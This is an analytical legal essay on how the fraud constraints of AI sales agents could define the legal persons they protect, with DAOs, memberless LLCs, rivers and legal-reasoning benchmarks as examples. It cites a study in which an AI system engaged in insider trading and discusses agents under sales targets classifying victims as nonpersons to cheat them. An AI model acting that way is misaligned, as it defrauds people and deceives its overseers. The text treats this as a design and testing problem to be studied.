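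The argument about New York's text seems to favour Bayern, but a judge might still refuse to let a rule designed for a short transition support a company indefinitely. Bayern therefore offers two alternatives. The founder can form two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and then leave both. Or the founder can recruit 1,000 scattered members, require 990 of them to approve any change, and pay 20 to vote against everything. LoPucki doubts that an LLC can last long without members but accepts that the paired LLCs would work.

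Bayern's argument has to succeed in only one state's courts, because other American states leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it is registered. Recognition outside the United States is less certain. In *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, Bayern, Burri and colleagues looked for comparable structures in German, Swiss and British law. But Burri warns in *How to Bestow Legal Personality on Your Artificial Intelligence* that countries recognize each other's companies on the assumption that they know what those companies are for. A German court might reject an LLC designed to have no owner even if it accepted one whose owner was absent.

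Some jurisdictions have partly closed this gap. A DAO in the Marshall Islands dissolves when all its members have resigned, and the requirement of human control would make two entities that own each other vulnerable. A Cayman foundation company can continue without members, but UNCITRAL notes that it must have a licensed resident secretary and a board of directors.

### Whether a ban on AI-run companies could work

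Bayern has argued that legislatures can easily amend their LLC statutes if they dislike companies run by software. LoPucki thinks competition between states would defeat a ban on such companies. A founder can register a company in one place, do business almost anywhere else, and keep the company law of the place of registration. If a state banned these companies, founders would register elsewhere and the state would lose their fees.

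Existing companies could also move their registration to a more permissive state. A company can form a new company there, then sell its assets to the new company or merge into it. Many American states also let a company from elsewhere convert directly into one of theirs. None of this requires moving an office or a server. California applies some of its own company law to companies that are registered elsewhere but operate mainly in California, but LoPucki points out that those rules govern relations among shareholders and directors. They have little effect on a company that an algorithm controls.

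The record since 2018 partly supports LoPucki. Congress passed a law requiring companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, although LoPucki had cited a forecast that gave an earlier bill a 1 percent chance of passing. The reporting duty took effect in 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. The Marshall Islands, however, still requires human control of DAOs, even though it competes to register them from around the world. The requirement may lose it some customers, but it protects the country's reputation with banks and trading partners.

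LoPucki also concedes that governments can seize a company's local assets and set conditions for doing business within their borders, so the argument is stronger against a ban on forming AI-run companies than against rules on what they do. But formation is what matters for an AI constraint, because under the creation rule and the any-system rule, a single permissive state can bring software-run companies into the protected class even if the other 49 American states ban them.

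### Attempts up to late 2026

AI agents have begun to form and run companies, though none of the known examples clearly lacks a human owner. In spring 2026 ClawBank, a project that builds financial services for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed its own corporation. Griffin (2026), in *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account*, reports that Manfred applied to the Internal Revenue Service for an employer identification number. A company is created by a filing with a state, not by a tax number, and the IRS normally requires applicants to name a human as the responsible party. Tradebytes (2026) adds that Manfred was built to trade cryptocurrency but could not yet do so. Even if Manfred completed every form itself, someone could still own the company.

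According to Quinn, an AI agent called Luna has managed a shop in San Francisco since April 2026, setting prices and hiring staff. An agent can do this under an ordinary company's name, without any new legal form.

Delaware is considering an "artificial intelligence company" that an AI agent would manage day to day (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026, *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*). Its one member, a person or an entity, would have to keep it adequately funded but would not be liable for the company's debts except in cases such as fraud. A committee would decide which companies could take part, each company would have to tell its counterparties that it was a test, and the programme would end after 30 months.

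Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that without such a legal form, autonomous businesses will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. Like LoPucki, they start from these businesses' ability to move, but they conclude that Delaware should admit them under supervision. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that one of the two, as Secretary of State, would help run the programme and that the other founded the firm developing it.

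Jenkins (2026) asks why anyone would want to shield the owners of dangerous AI from liability, and reports that the law professor Ann Lipton doubts the form would provide the intended protection. On October 26 the chairman of the House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Quinn reports that nobody had introduced the bill by November 19.

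The proposed company would be easier to handle than a memberless LLC, because it has a known member and a public notice of what it is. Arbel and co-authors (2026) go further and propose companies that AI systems run but humans own, so that the law can tie an AI system's actions to a human owner.

### Requiring a genuine link

A designer could require an entity to have a real connection to the state that registered it before the system's prohibitions protect it. The best-known precedent is the case of Friedrich Nottebohm, a German who had lived in Guatemala since 1905 and became a citizen of Liechtenstein in October 1939, weeks after the Second World War began. In 1943 Guatemala arrested him and handed him over to US forces, who interned him in the United States until 1946. Guatemala also seized his property. In 1955 the International Court of Justice held that Liechtenstein could not bring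 a claim against Guatemala on his behalf, because his connection to Liechtenstein was too weak.

To apply this test to a company, an AI agent would need to know where the company's staff, managers and customers are. Small companies rarely publish this, and a rented office can make a company appear to operate where it doesn't. The test would also exclude the Marshall Islands DAO in the running example, whose only link to the country may be its registered agent. The test works much better for rivers, because the AI agent can check on a map which country they flow through.

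### Denying the benefits of registration

Many investment treaties have a clause that lets a state deny protection to a company owned by outsiders that does no substantial business in its home country. The majority in *Tokios Tokelés* noted that Ukraine had agreed to such clauses in other treaties but not in its treaty with Lithuania. In a 2005 case against Bulgaria, a tribunal held that the state had to announce the denial and that the denial applied only to the future.

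A developer or a public body could keep a list of entities to leave out when the agent counts persons, and give each one notice and a chance to object. This suits an AI constraint better than letting the agent judge each company, because someone else makes the decision beforehand. The agent would only need to know the current list and whether it was authentic. The deployer must not be able to edit the list, because otherwise the German firm could add the river just before it sends the application.

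### Looking through to human controllers

The agent could count the humans who own or control companies instead of the companies themselves. The miner's 10,000 LLCs would then have no more weight than their owners. But the agent often cannot find out who those humans are. Marshall Islands DAOs must report certain owners' names, passport numbers and blockchain wallets to the registrar, but the act does not open these reports to the public. The EU's highest court struck down general public access to ownership registers in 2022.

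Owners can also hide from the people who collect this information. LoPucki describes an experiment in which the political scientist J. C. Sharman asked 54 firms in 22 countries to form a company for a fictitious business. Seventeen were willing to do so without independent proof of identity. Sharman also opened an account at one of the five largest US banks for a Nevada company, using a scan of a driving licence with an old address.

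The agent could give a company separate weight only if the company proves that different people own it, so the agent would not have to uncover the owners itself. A company that offers no proof would lose its separate weight in an electricity shortage, but the agent would still be prohibited from defrauding it.

### Setting a cut-off date

A cut-off date is much easier for the agent to apply. Let t₀ be the time when the agent begins to deal with x or when a shortage or dispute becomes foreseeable, whichever is earlier. For questions that involve counting, the agent could include x only if x ∈ P(C(x),t₀), meaning that x was already a person at t₀ under the law that created it. A register usually gives the date of formation, and the agent's log gives the date of first contact. Foreseeability is harder to date, although a public forecast or an official announcement will often settle it. The miner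 could still avoid the test by buying shelf companies, which dealers register in advance and sell years later.

For fraud, a strict cut-off would be dangerous because it would let the agent cheat every company founded after t₀. The constraint should instead protect x if it was a person at t₀ or is one at the time of the act:

x ∈ P(C(x),t₀) or x ∈ P(C(x),t).

New companies are then protected immediately, and a competitor gains nothing by having a company dissolved halfway through a deal. The agent has to be honest about the money whether or not it has passed to a new owner by then.

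### Ignoring status acquired for the purpose

The *Philip Morris* tribunal looked at why the group had restructured. It had four years to decide, with witnesses and internal documents to draw on. An AI agent applying the same test would need evidence of the founders' motives, but would usually have only dates and circumstances. It might also have a reason to prefer one answer. If a sales agent could disregard any company formed to avoid being defrauded, falling behind on its target would give it an incentive to find that motive.

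Considering the motive for registering makes sense only where a person or institution outside the deployer's control judges that motive, and where the registration would hurt somebody else. It might justify disregarding the miner's companies. It should never allow an agent to defraud a company on the grounds that its founders registered it for protection, since that is a legitimate reason to register.

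### How exploitable each rule is

The table compares the rules without these remedies and excludes human beings. Most of the weaknesses in the column on many entities disappear if the constraint forbids only fraud.

| Rule | Registering to gain protection | Registering many entities | Moving the agent or dispute | Removing a rival's status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation rule | Works, often for $50 to $110 | Works; $500,000 for 10,000 LLCs in New Mexico | Fails | Works if the home state dissolves the entity or withdraws its status |
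| Conduct rule | Works where the governing law recognizes the entity | Works where it recognizes the companies | Works for the price of a server or a $59 subsidiary; much harder under the place of harm | Works through dissolution or a change in the governing law |
| Any-system rule | Works if one state accepts the entity | Works, and the most permissive state sets the price | Fails | Usually works for a dissolved company; otherwise every state that counts the entity must stop |
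| Every-system rule | Fails if any state refuses recognition | Fails if any state refuses recognition | Unnecessary, since one state's refusal already applies everywhere | Easiest, since one state is enough |
| Threshold rule | Works for ordinary companies, rarely for new kinds of entity | Works for ordinary companies | Fails | Usually works for a dissolved company; one state's change of law matters only at the threshold |
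| Status-free rule | Unnecessary, since registration changes nothing | Fails if the test counts human beings | Fails | Fails |

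## Whether the protected class should change when the law changes

An AI constraint can protect whoever the law recognized as a person on a fixed date, or it can follow the law as legislatures and courts change it. Lawyers call the first a static reference and the second a dynamic reference. Shepard (2023), in *Conformity to federal tax statutes*, a memorandum for Vermont's legislators, describes the static kind as a "snapshot" of the law. Many American states borrow the federal definition of income for their tax codes, and between them they use both kinds of reference. According to the Tax Foundation, 24 states follow federal amendments automatically, including Oregon, which has done so since 1997. Some others use the federal code as it stood on a set date until their legislatures adopt a later version.

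Drafters often leave it unclear whether a reference to other law means that law as it stood at the time or as it later changes. In 1945 Congress gave international organizations the "same immunity" from lawsuits as foreign governments, which almost nobody could sue at the time. In 1976 it allowed lawsuits over foreign governments' commercial activities. Villagers in India who lived near a coal-fired power plant later sued the International Finance Corporation, the development bank that had financed the plant. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the bank had only the narrower immunity that foreign governments have now. As Lawfare explains, the majority relied on a canon of interpretation under which a reference to a specific section of another statute adopts the text in force when the reference was enacted, while a reference to a general subject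 adopts the law as it develops. Justice Breyer, the only dissenter, found no "hard-and-fast rule" that such words mean today's law. A designer can avoid the dispute by writing the date, or the words "as amended", into the constraint.

A static reference should fix the rules for legal personhood at a given date, but not the list of persons who meet them, since a fixed list would leave newer companies unprotected. Let Q(J,s,t) be the set of beings and entities that, at time t, meet the conditions for legal personhood that legal system J had at time s. A static reference fixes s and applies the rules from that time to today's facts. A dynamic reference sets s = t, which gives P(J,t), the set of persons under the law at time t. With s fixed in 2021, the protected class includes a Delaware corporation founded today but excludes a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) formed under the Marshall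 Islands act of 2022.

### Borrowing another lawmaker's future decisions

According to *Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law* (Dorf, 2008), a legislature that adopts another government's law, including its future changes, saves the work of rewriting its own statutes, may get better rules than it would have written, and can solve problems that governments can only solve by acting together. A developer whose constraint followed the law in this way would likewise not have to rewrite the constraint after every amendment in thirty countries, and agents from different companies would agree more often about who is a person.

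The drawback is that outsiders acquire lawmaking power. Dorf thinks the loss to democracy grows as the arrangement becomes harder to undo, until it comes close to giving up sovereignty. Oregon's link to federal tax law is easy to undo, and a bill there would have suspended it for the 2025 tax year. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can similarly change the reference in an update. If it publishes the model's weights, so that anyone can run a copy, it can no longer change the reference in every copy.

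Dorf distinguishes three kinds of legal borrowing: a state can borrow from the federal government, the federal government can borrow from a state, and one country can borrow from another. Dorf found few real examples of the third kind. One is a newly independent country that fills gaps in its law with the law of its former ruler, including laws the ruler enacts after independence. An AI constraint that follows the law of the Marshall Islands is most like the third kind, because the legislature there has no obligation to the people the agent deals with elsewhere.

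The democratic objection is weaker against a company than against a country. An AI company has no electorate, so its customers lose no vote when it defers to a parliament. Dorf also accepts that some delegations make a political system more accountable overall. But as with Californian law in Nairobi, deferring only helps people who can vote for that parliament.

### What courts have made of it

The Lacey Act contains one of the broadest dynamic references in American law. Under the act, it is a federal offence to import fish, wildlife or plants taken in violation of any foreign law, including laws that foreign governments have yet to write. Congress passed the act in 1900 to help states catch poachers. In the 1930s it extended the act to wildlife taken in violation of foreign law, and in 2008 it added foreign plants.

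Larkin (2015) argues in *The Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law* that this is unconstitutional. Congress never considered those laws, and American voters cannot remove the officials who make them. The act also gives a dictator's decree the same weight as a democratic statute, and some of the laws are hard to find or read. When the Justice Department investigated the guitar maker Gibson, it relied on an order from Madagascar that it first had to translate. But federal courts have so far rejected the challenges to the act.

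One appeals court reasoned that a foreign offence is "simply a fact" that describes the imported goods. Larkin replies that prosecutors have to prove the offence as an element of the crime. An AI constraint could prompt the same argument, since a new statute that makes a river a legal person changes both a fact about the river and what an agent may do. But a constraint gives foreign legislatures less power than the Lacey Act does. Under that act, Madagascar writes the prohibition itself, whereas under a constraint against taking money by deception, a foreign legislature can only add victims.

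State courts have often been stricter about borrowed law. *Why Incorporation May Be Unconstitutional* (2013) describes a 1975 California case in which a court overturned a conviction for catching too much yellowfin tuna, partly because the state had adopted federal catch limits together with any future revisions. In *McFaddin v. Jackson* (1987), by contrast, a Tennessee court read a 1978 tax act as including an amendment Congress made in 1982, which determined the tax on the joint accounts of someone who died in 1983. Rossi reports that many state decisions forbid legislatures to adopt future federal law, but argues that a blanket ban does not fit the principles behind it, such as transparency and accountability.

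These limits apply to legislatures, so a private developer may use a dynamic reference. They would matter if a state required developers to use one. A California statute ordering AI agents to protect anyone whom any other country later recognizes as a person would be open to the argument that succeeded in the tuna case.

### When a status begins, ends or goes to appeal

A definition that a model learned in training is static until the developer retrains the model. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, lists as an advantage of law that its sources, such as statutes and court decisions, are "machine-learnable". But a model trained on them learns law from many years at once, and a thousand documents that describe an old rule may outweigh the one that repeals it, which leaves the date s unclear. Kolt and colleagues suggest giving AI systems regularly updated legal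 knowledge bases for each jurisdiction, which a system could consult when it acts. This makes the reference dynamic, with a delay as long as the gap between updates.

| Event | Definition learned in training | Definition looked up at the time of the act |
|---|---|---|
| A state creates a new kind of person | Leaves it out until retraining | Includes it once the law takes effect |
| A state withdraws a status | Keeps protecting the holder until retraining | Stops protecting the holder at once |
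| A higher court stays an order that granted a status | Depends on whether the training data include the order and the stay | Includes the holder until the stay, then stops |
| A court annuls a status retroactively | Changes nothing until retraining | Stops protecting the holder from then on, but does not excuse earlier fraud |

The delay in the middle column can help or harm the same people. If a government stripped a minority of legal personhood, a model trained earlier would go on protecting them. But an agent still using Virginia's 1860 law after the Civil War could have cheated people who had since been freed. Protecting every human being regardless of the law removes both problems, so the choice of date mostly affects organizations, natural objects, embryos and AI systems.

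A model trained on the 2017 order about the Ganges, but not on the later stay, might still protect the Indian stretch of the river as a person today. A designer could tell the agent to wait until all appeals are over, but a newly recognized person might then wait years for protection. Where the constraint only forbids fraud, it is better for the agent to apply an order from the day it takes effect and stop if a higher court suspends it.

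Retroactive rulings are harder. In *United States v. McNab* (2003), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the convictions of four people involved in importing lobsters from Honduras, three of whom had received sentences of more than eight years. Many of the lobster tails in a seized shipment were shorter than the 5.5 inches that Honduran rules required. Honduran officials had confirmed the size limit before the trial, but after the verdict a Honduran court annulled it because the government had issued it improperly. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the convictions, reasoning that the limit had been valid when the lobsters arrived. It worried that a future defendant with the right connections could otherwise persuade a foreign government to cancel the law behind a conviction. Judge Fay dissented, arguing that American judges had to accept the Honduran courts' ruling that the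 limit was void.

Fay's argument is strong where somebody may go to prison, and Honduran law gives criminal defendants the benefit of later changes in the law. But an AI constraint has to guide an agent before it acts, when the agent can only use the law it can find. If the agent could rely on a possible annulment, a deployer who wanted to cheat a river could always point to a pending appeal.

### A state that makes AI systems persons

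No country has clearly made an AI system a person yet, but suppose a small state lets AI systems register as legal persons that can own money. Under a dynamic creation rule or a dynamic any-system rule, the German firm's sales agent would have to be honest with every registered system from the day it registered.

Expanding the protected class burdens the firm little under a prohibition on fraud, but it could have much wider effects under a prohibition on harming persons. Developers may use one AI system to monitor others and stop them when they misbehave. If a foreign legislature voted to treat AI systems as persons, and stopping one counted as harming it, the monitor could no longer do its job. The number of protected systems could also rise very fast, because an operator can start thousands of copies of a program in an afternoon. An AI agent that drafts bills for legislators could even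 help write the statute that makes it a protected person, much as the court in *McNab* feared that defendants would lobby for a change in their favour.

A static reference prevents all of this until the developer decides otherwise, but a developer that owns millions of copies of a model has a financial reason not to recognize them as possible victims. If the small state's legislature was right that these systems can be wronged, other agents could keep wronging them until the developer updated the reference.

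A designer can set different rules for different prohibitions. The class protected from fraud could change automatically with the law, while wider prohibitions would cover a new kind of nonhuman person only after a review. Maryland treats federal tax changes similarly. According to ITEP, an American tax research institute, the state adopts most minor changes automatically but delays for one year any change that would cost it more than $5 million, so that its legislature can decide whether to adopt it.

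### Who should be able to change the class

Under a dynamic reference, whoever makes the law changes the protected class, while under a static one the developer does so by choosing when to retrain the model and on which texts.

Legislatures have the best claim to create new kinds of person, because they debate in public and voters can replace their members. That claim is good within their own territory but weak elsewhere, which is a reason to let them add entities to the protected class for prohibitions that burden other people little. Courts can respond to cases that no legislator foresaw, but their rulings can be appealed, so the AI system needs to know whether a higher court has suspended them.

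Developers already write the specifications for their models and can correct a mistaken entry within days. They should keep that technical role, with a public record of each change and the law behind it. Deployers should have less power, because they are the ones who would have a particular victim in mind. If the German firm could set the date s, it would choose 2016, the year before New Zealand made the Whanganui River a person. A deployer could safely add entities to the class for its own agent, but should not be able to remove any.

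An international body would belong to no single government or company. But Dorf points out that countries get the benefits of such a body only if they make the transfer of power nearly irrevocable, and that a seat in its meetings does not fully make up for what their voters lose. The body would also be slow, as UNCITRAL's postponement of its work on DAOs suggests. It seems better suited to checking changes that others make to the list than to writing the list itself.

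### Making removal harder than addition

Such a check could be part of an asymmetric rule. The constraint would protect more human beings as soon as a law recognized them as persons, but if a law removed anyone or anything from the class, the constraint would continue to protect them until an independent reviewer approved the removal. No author has proposed this rule for AI constraints.

The case for it rests on the unequal cost of mistakes. Let p be the probability that x ought to have protection, L the loss to x if the agent wrongly treats x as unprotected, and c the cost to others if the agent wrongly protects x. Dropping x has an expected cost of pL, and keeping x has an expected cost of (1 − p)c. The agent should therefore keep x if

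p > c/(L + c).

Suppose a false invoice would cost x $9,000, and being honest with x would cost the firm $10 in extra checks. The agent should then keep protecting x even if there is only a 0.12 percent chance that x deserves protection. In an electricity shortage, protecting one party means cutting off another, so protecting x may do as much harm as failing to protect it. If so, the chance needed to justify protection rises to 50 percent, and there is no longer a reason to favour keeping x in the protected class over removing it.

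American voting law once worked in a comparable way. From 1965, certain states and counties, mostly in the South, needed federal approval to change their voting rules. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that approval depended mainly on whether a change would leave minority voters worse off. An AI constraint with a similar check would have kept protecting Jews after Nazi Germany stripped them of citizenship, and the Russian organization Memorial after its dissolution.

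If the constraint already has a floor for all human beings, the part of the rule about additions matters only before birth, where it is contested. Someone who believes an embryo is a human being would say that Alabama's ruling must take effect at once, while others would treat it as a new nonhuman entry and send it to the reviewer. The designer has to settle this in advance, using the floor's definition of a human being.

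Reviewing every removal would be unworkable. Britain's company register alone loses several hundred thousand companies in a normal year, nearly all because their owners closed them or let them lapse. The review should cover changes in the law and dissolutions that a government imposes, while ordinary closures under unchanged law should take effect without review.

The more serious objection is that the rule entrenches mistakes. Suppose the small state finds that fraudsters use its registered AI systems to hide assets, and repeals the act. Agents elsewhere would continue to protect the systems until the reviewer removed them. If other states pass similar acts and repeal them, the class grows with each one and shrinks only when the reviewer acts. The voting law had a similar problem too. It used election data from 1964, 1968 and 1972 to decide which places needed approval, and in 2013 the Supreme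 Court struck the formula down as out of date.

Under the rule, an agent also accepts a legislature's vote to pass a statute but delays acting on its vote to repeal it, even though the members who repeal it have the same mandate as those who passed it. A voter could fairly ask why. There is a good reason to do this for human beings, because a majority should not be able to vote a minority out of the protected class, but the reason is much weaker for a river or a registered AI system.

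A deadline would answer most of this objection. The removal of a nonhuman entity could take effect after a year unless the reviewer gave reasons to refuse it, so that a failed experiment would not stay protected forever because the reviewer neglected the file. For human beings, a removal should fail if the reviewer did not rule on it by the deadline. A deadline would not settle who appoints the reviewer, which matters a great deal if the developer pays for the reviews.

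## Whether AI systems can identify and apply the right law

An AI agent has to work out who belongs to the protected class when it acts, whoever controls changes to that class. An agent that sends thousands of invoices a day has seconds to decide questions that might take a lawyer a week, such as whether an unregistered DAO is a person in six countries. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the best models choose well between legal systems when given the facts and the legal texts, but are less reliable when they have to supply these themselves.

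### Five steps

Under the conduct rule, an agent considering the false application to the Whanganui River's fund has to:

1. Find the facts that link the case to a legal system, such as where the river would lose the money.
2. Choose the governing law, which is New Zealand's if the place of harm is the connecting factor.
3. Find that law's current rule on who is a person, including the 2017 act.
4. Check that the act covers this river and that the river can own money.
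5. Decide what to do if it is still unsure.

The last step is necessary under every rule, but the others vary.

| Rule | Linking facts | Choice of law | Current rule on personhood | Status of the entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation rule | Where the entity was formed | Settled by the rule | The creating state's | Check a register or the statutory conditions |
| Conduct rule | Where the harm occurs, or another connecting factor | Needed, sometimes with renvoi | The governing law's, and often the home state's too | Same check |
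| Any-system rule | None | None | One legal system after another until one counts the entity | Same check in each system |
| Every-system rule | None | None | All legal systems, unless one excludes the entity | Same check in each system |
| Threshold rule | None | None | As many as it takes to reach or rule out the threshold | Same check in each system |
| Status-free rule | None | None | None | None, but the agent must find out who would lose and whether they pass the test |

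A designer can do some of this work in advance. A fixed connecting factor simplifies the second step, and with a static reference the agent doesn't have to search for later amendments.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose the agent gets the linking facts right in 95 percent of cases, the choice of law in 99 percent, the current rule in 90 percent, the entity's status in 95 percent and the final decision in 98 percent. These figures are invented for illustration. If errors at different steps are independent, so that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely, the agent gets all five right with probability

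0.95 × 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.79.

The errors are probably not independent, because an unusual entity such as a river is likely to cause trouble at several steps. Without assuming independence, the result could be anywhere from 77 percent, if no two errors occur in the same case, to 90 percent, if all the other errors occur in cases where the agent also gets the current rule wrong.

An agent that makes a mistake along the way often still reaches the right answer about an ordinary company, since nearly every legal system counts one as a person. If 95 percent of the faulty chains end in the right answer, the agent is right about 99 percent of the time. Legal systems disagree about rivers and unregistered DAOs, so perhaps only half of the faulty chains would end in the right answer, and the agent would be right about 89 percent of the time. Running the agent again may not help, because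 copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and all of them could wrongly leave a river unprotected.

The any-system and every-system rules avoid the choice of law but require many more checks. Suppose an agent checks 200 legal systems and has a 1 percent chance of error in each, again independently. Under the any-system rule, an entity that no state counts as a person has an 87 percent chance of being wrongly counted as one (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Under the every-system rule, an entity that every state recognizes has the same chance of being wrongly excluded. The first mistake does little harm if the constraint only forbids fraud, but the second could permit the agent to cheat almost anyone whom a human floor doesn't protect.

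### Choosing the applicable law

In *Silicon Formalism*, the most direct test of the second step, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case that two other researchers had written for 61 US federal judges. A driver had injured a passenger, and the court had to decide whether to apply Kansas law, which capped part of the damages at $250,000, or Nebraska law, which allowed the full $750,000. Half the versions of the case placed the court in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place of the accident. The others placed it in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The two researchers who wrote the case designed it so that this was the state where both people lived.

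GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while the judges did so in 52 percent of their decisions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent. Older models that do not reason step by step were the only ones to do worse than the judges, and only slightly, so scores from before 2025 are mostly of historical interest.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges. Posner and Saran point out that South Dakota's test leaves room for discretion, and that judges may have avoided the cap because it seemed unjust to a badly injured woman. The 200 runs also covered only eight versions of one case. Most importantly for an AI constraint, the model received the facts, both sides' arguments and the full text of every source they cited, whereas an agent deciding whether to send an invoice has no opposing lawyer to point out that the river is a legal person in New Zealand.

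Another cross-border test, reported in *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints* (Ma, Lai and colleagues, 2025), produced much lower scores. It used 60 invented cases about which EU country's courts could hear a dispute. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) stresses that this is a different question from which law applies. But both questions require the model to pick out the facts that link a dispute to a country and apply technical rules to them.

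With basic instructions, GPT-5.6 Luna on a low reasoning setting met the standard in 73 of 180 runs, or 40.6 percent. To meet it, an answer needed the right conclusion, type of jurisdiction and legal provisions, and had to say correctly whether it depended on missing facts. Giving the model relevant legal texts raised the score to 53.3 percent. A fixed answer format, automatic checks and one chance to correct errors raised it to 79.4 percent. The last figure may overstate performance on new cases, because Ma and colleagues developed the search tool on the same 60 cases. Expert reviewers also found that an answer could pass the checks while confusing the courts of a country with those of a particular city.

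### Keeping legal systems apart

An agent that sells in thirty countries must also avoid applying one country's rule in another. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with identical facts under the laws of China, California and Germany. In one example, a 16-year-old buys an online membership. In China the contract may depend on a guardian's approval, in California the teenager may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a legal representative's consent. The benchmark contains 6,149 questions on 55 legal issues, and the researchers used about a fifth of the questions for testing.

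| Model | Correct answer for one named legal system | Correct combination for all three | Correct match of each legal system to its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 99.1% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% |

In the last task, the models had to assign conclusions from a shared pool that included plausible but wrong ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that models can learn the rules of several legal systems and still match a rule to the wrong system.

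The low scores may partly reflect the matching task's format or scoring, not only legal confusion. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and a third model had to agree on each question's answer before human reviewers saw it, yet models closely related to the first two failed most of the matching task. The high scores in the first column matter more for an agent that already knows which law to apply, though even there GPT-5.6 scored only 60 out of 100 for citing the right legal sources. None of the questions came from company law or concerned who counts as a legal person.

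### Assuming a country that nobody named

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short prompts that named no country, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage". They ran each prompt in English and Chinese with three different system prompts (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), which produced 2,520 responses.

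Without a system prompt, 29 percent of American models' answers to English prompts assumed US rules. Most of their other answers compared countries or gave only general principles. When the system prompt required a single answer, 74.5 percent of all responses to English prompts assumed US rules, and 53.3 percent of responses to Chinese prompts assumed China's. All seven models showed this pattern.

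Demanding a single answer more closely resembles an agent's situation, since an agent must either send an invoice or not and can't reply with a comparison of six countries. If the employee in the German firm's London office writes in English, the agent might apply American law to a fund in New Zealand. However, the prompts contained no clues about the country, while a real agent would usually see addresses, currencies and contracts. *WildSEEK* (2026), a set of tests for models that look up information, checks for this mistake. It marks down an answer that treats American law as universal when nothing in the question points to the United States, unless the answer clearly says that it covers only American rules.

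### Finding the current rule

The third step is hardest when the law is new, as it often is for DAOs and rivers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) includes a question about a tax ruling issued too late to be in the models' training data, and another about which article of a 2022 statute sets out the requirements for conciliators. On the second kind of question, models tend to give an approximate article number. An approximate answer can be badly wrong about personhood. For example, an agent that applies Wyoming's nonprofit act without its 100-member minimum would wrongly treat an association of 60 people as a legal person.

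Knowing the rule isn't enough to complete the fourth step either, because the agent also needs facts that may not be recorded, and better legal reasoning can't supply them. The agent can look up a Marshall Islands DAO in a register, but a Swiss association may not be registered anywhere, and a Wyoming association may not know how many members it has.

### Whether agents follow the law they know

A model may identify the law correctly and break it anyway. Kolt and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which an AI system engaged in insider trading, and they criticize most legal tests for measuring skill instead of compliance. The exceptions they list include three 2025 benchmarks on European law, covering areas such as the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Hu and co-authors ask models to judge whether described conduct complies with these two laws.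 Marino and co-authors ask them to judge the technical documentation of fictional AI systems against the AI Act. Lichkovski and co-authors give an agent ordinary tasks that it can carry out legally or illegally and examine what it does, so their benchmark is the closest of the three to the false invoices.

All three specify in advance that EU law applies, so they leave out the first two steps. *Can Large Language Models Detect Real-World Android Software Compliance Violations?* (2025) compares several laws and found that six models performed unevenly across them when judging fragments of software, and often struggled to locate the violation. But those models were inspecting other people's software, and a model that can spot violations there may still commit its own under pressure to meet a sales target.

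### A test of personhood

No published evaluation tests whether an AI system can determine who is a legal person across jurisdictions. Kolt and colleagues call for tests of whether systems can identify the applicable jurisdiction, which is part of the problem. A fuller test could cover 40 entities in six legal systems on two dates, giving 480 cases. Ordinary companies would be the controls. The other entities would come in pairs that differ in one fact, such as a Wyoming association with 100 members and one with 99, or the Ganges in India in May and August 2017.

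Lawyers from each jurisdiction would write the answers, and "unsettled" would have to be an option. The model would also cite its source. *Place Matters* (2025) uses a suitable format, asking the same legal question about Los Angeles, London and Sydney and requiring a precise reference and a summary of the law. Some statutes should be fictional so the model could not rely on memory. Scoring each step separately would show whether the model chose the wrong law or misread the right one.

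In the second half of the test, the agent would have a sales target and an opportunity to send a false invoice, and the researchers would vary whether concluding that the victim was not a person would help the agent. If the agent classified more victims as nonpersons when it was behind on its target, its legal judgment would be biased even if its average score was good. The researchers should also report wrongful exclusions separately from wrongful inclusions, because only the exclusions would let the agent cheat someone. If the agent got all 480 cases right, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent, at 95 percent confidence, and that limit would apply only to cases like those in the test.

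### Databases, system prompts and location data

The up-to-date legal databases that Kolt and colleagues propose could make up for outdated training, but the evidence for them is mixed. Adding legal texts raised scores by 13 percentage points in a study by Ma and colleagues. Yang and colleagues, however, found that search brought only limited gains in well-sourced answers, since a model can retrieve the right statute and still link it to the wrong conclusion. The agent must also already know which country's database to search.

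Developers could easily translate some conditions, such as a minimum of 100 members, into computer code. The Marshall Islands' requirement of human control would be harder to translate because the statute doesn't define it.

The system prompt can name the jurisdiction or give rules for choosing it. Models answered almost perfectly in *CrossLex* when the question named one legal system, so naming the jurisdiction may prevent many mistakes. However, a single jurisdiction is wrong for an agent that deals with customers in thirty countries. A better prompt for that agent would state the connecting factor, for example "apply the law of the place where the other party would suffer the loss".

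Location data can show where a user's device appears to be. That helps if the user's location determines the governing law, but it gives little indication of where a company was formed or where a victim would lose money. Virtual private networks can also make a device in London appear to be in Utah.

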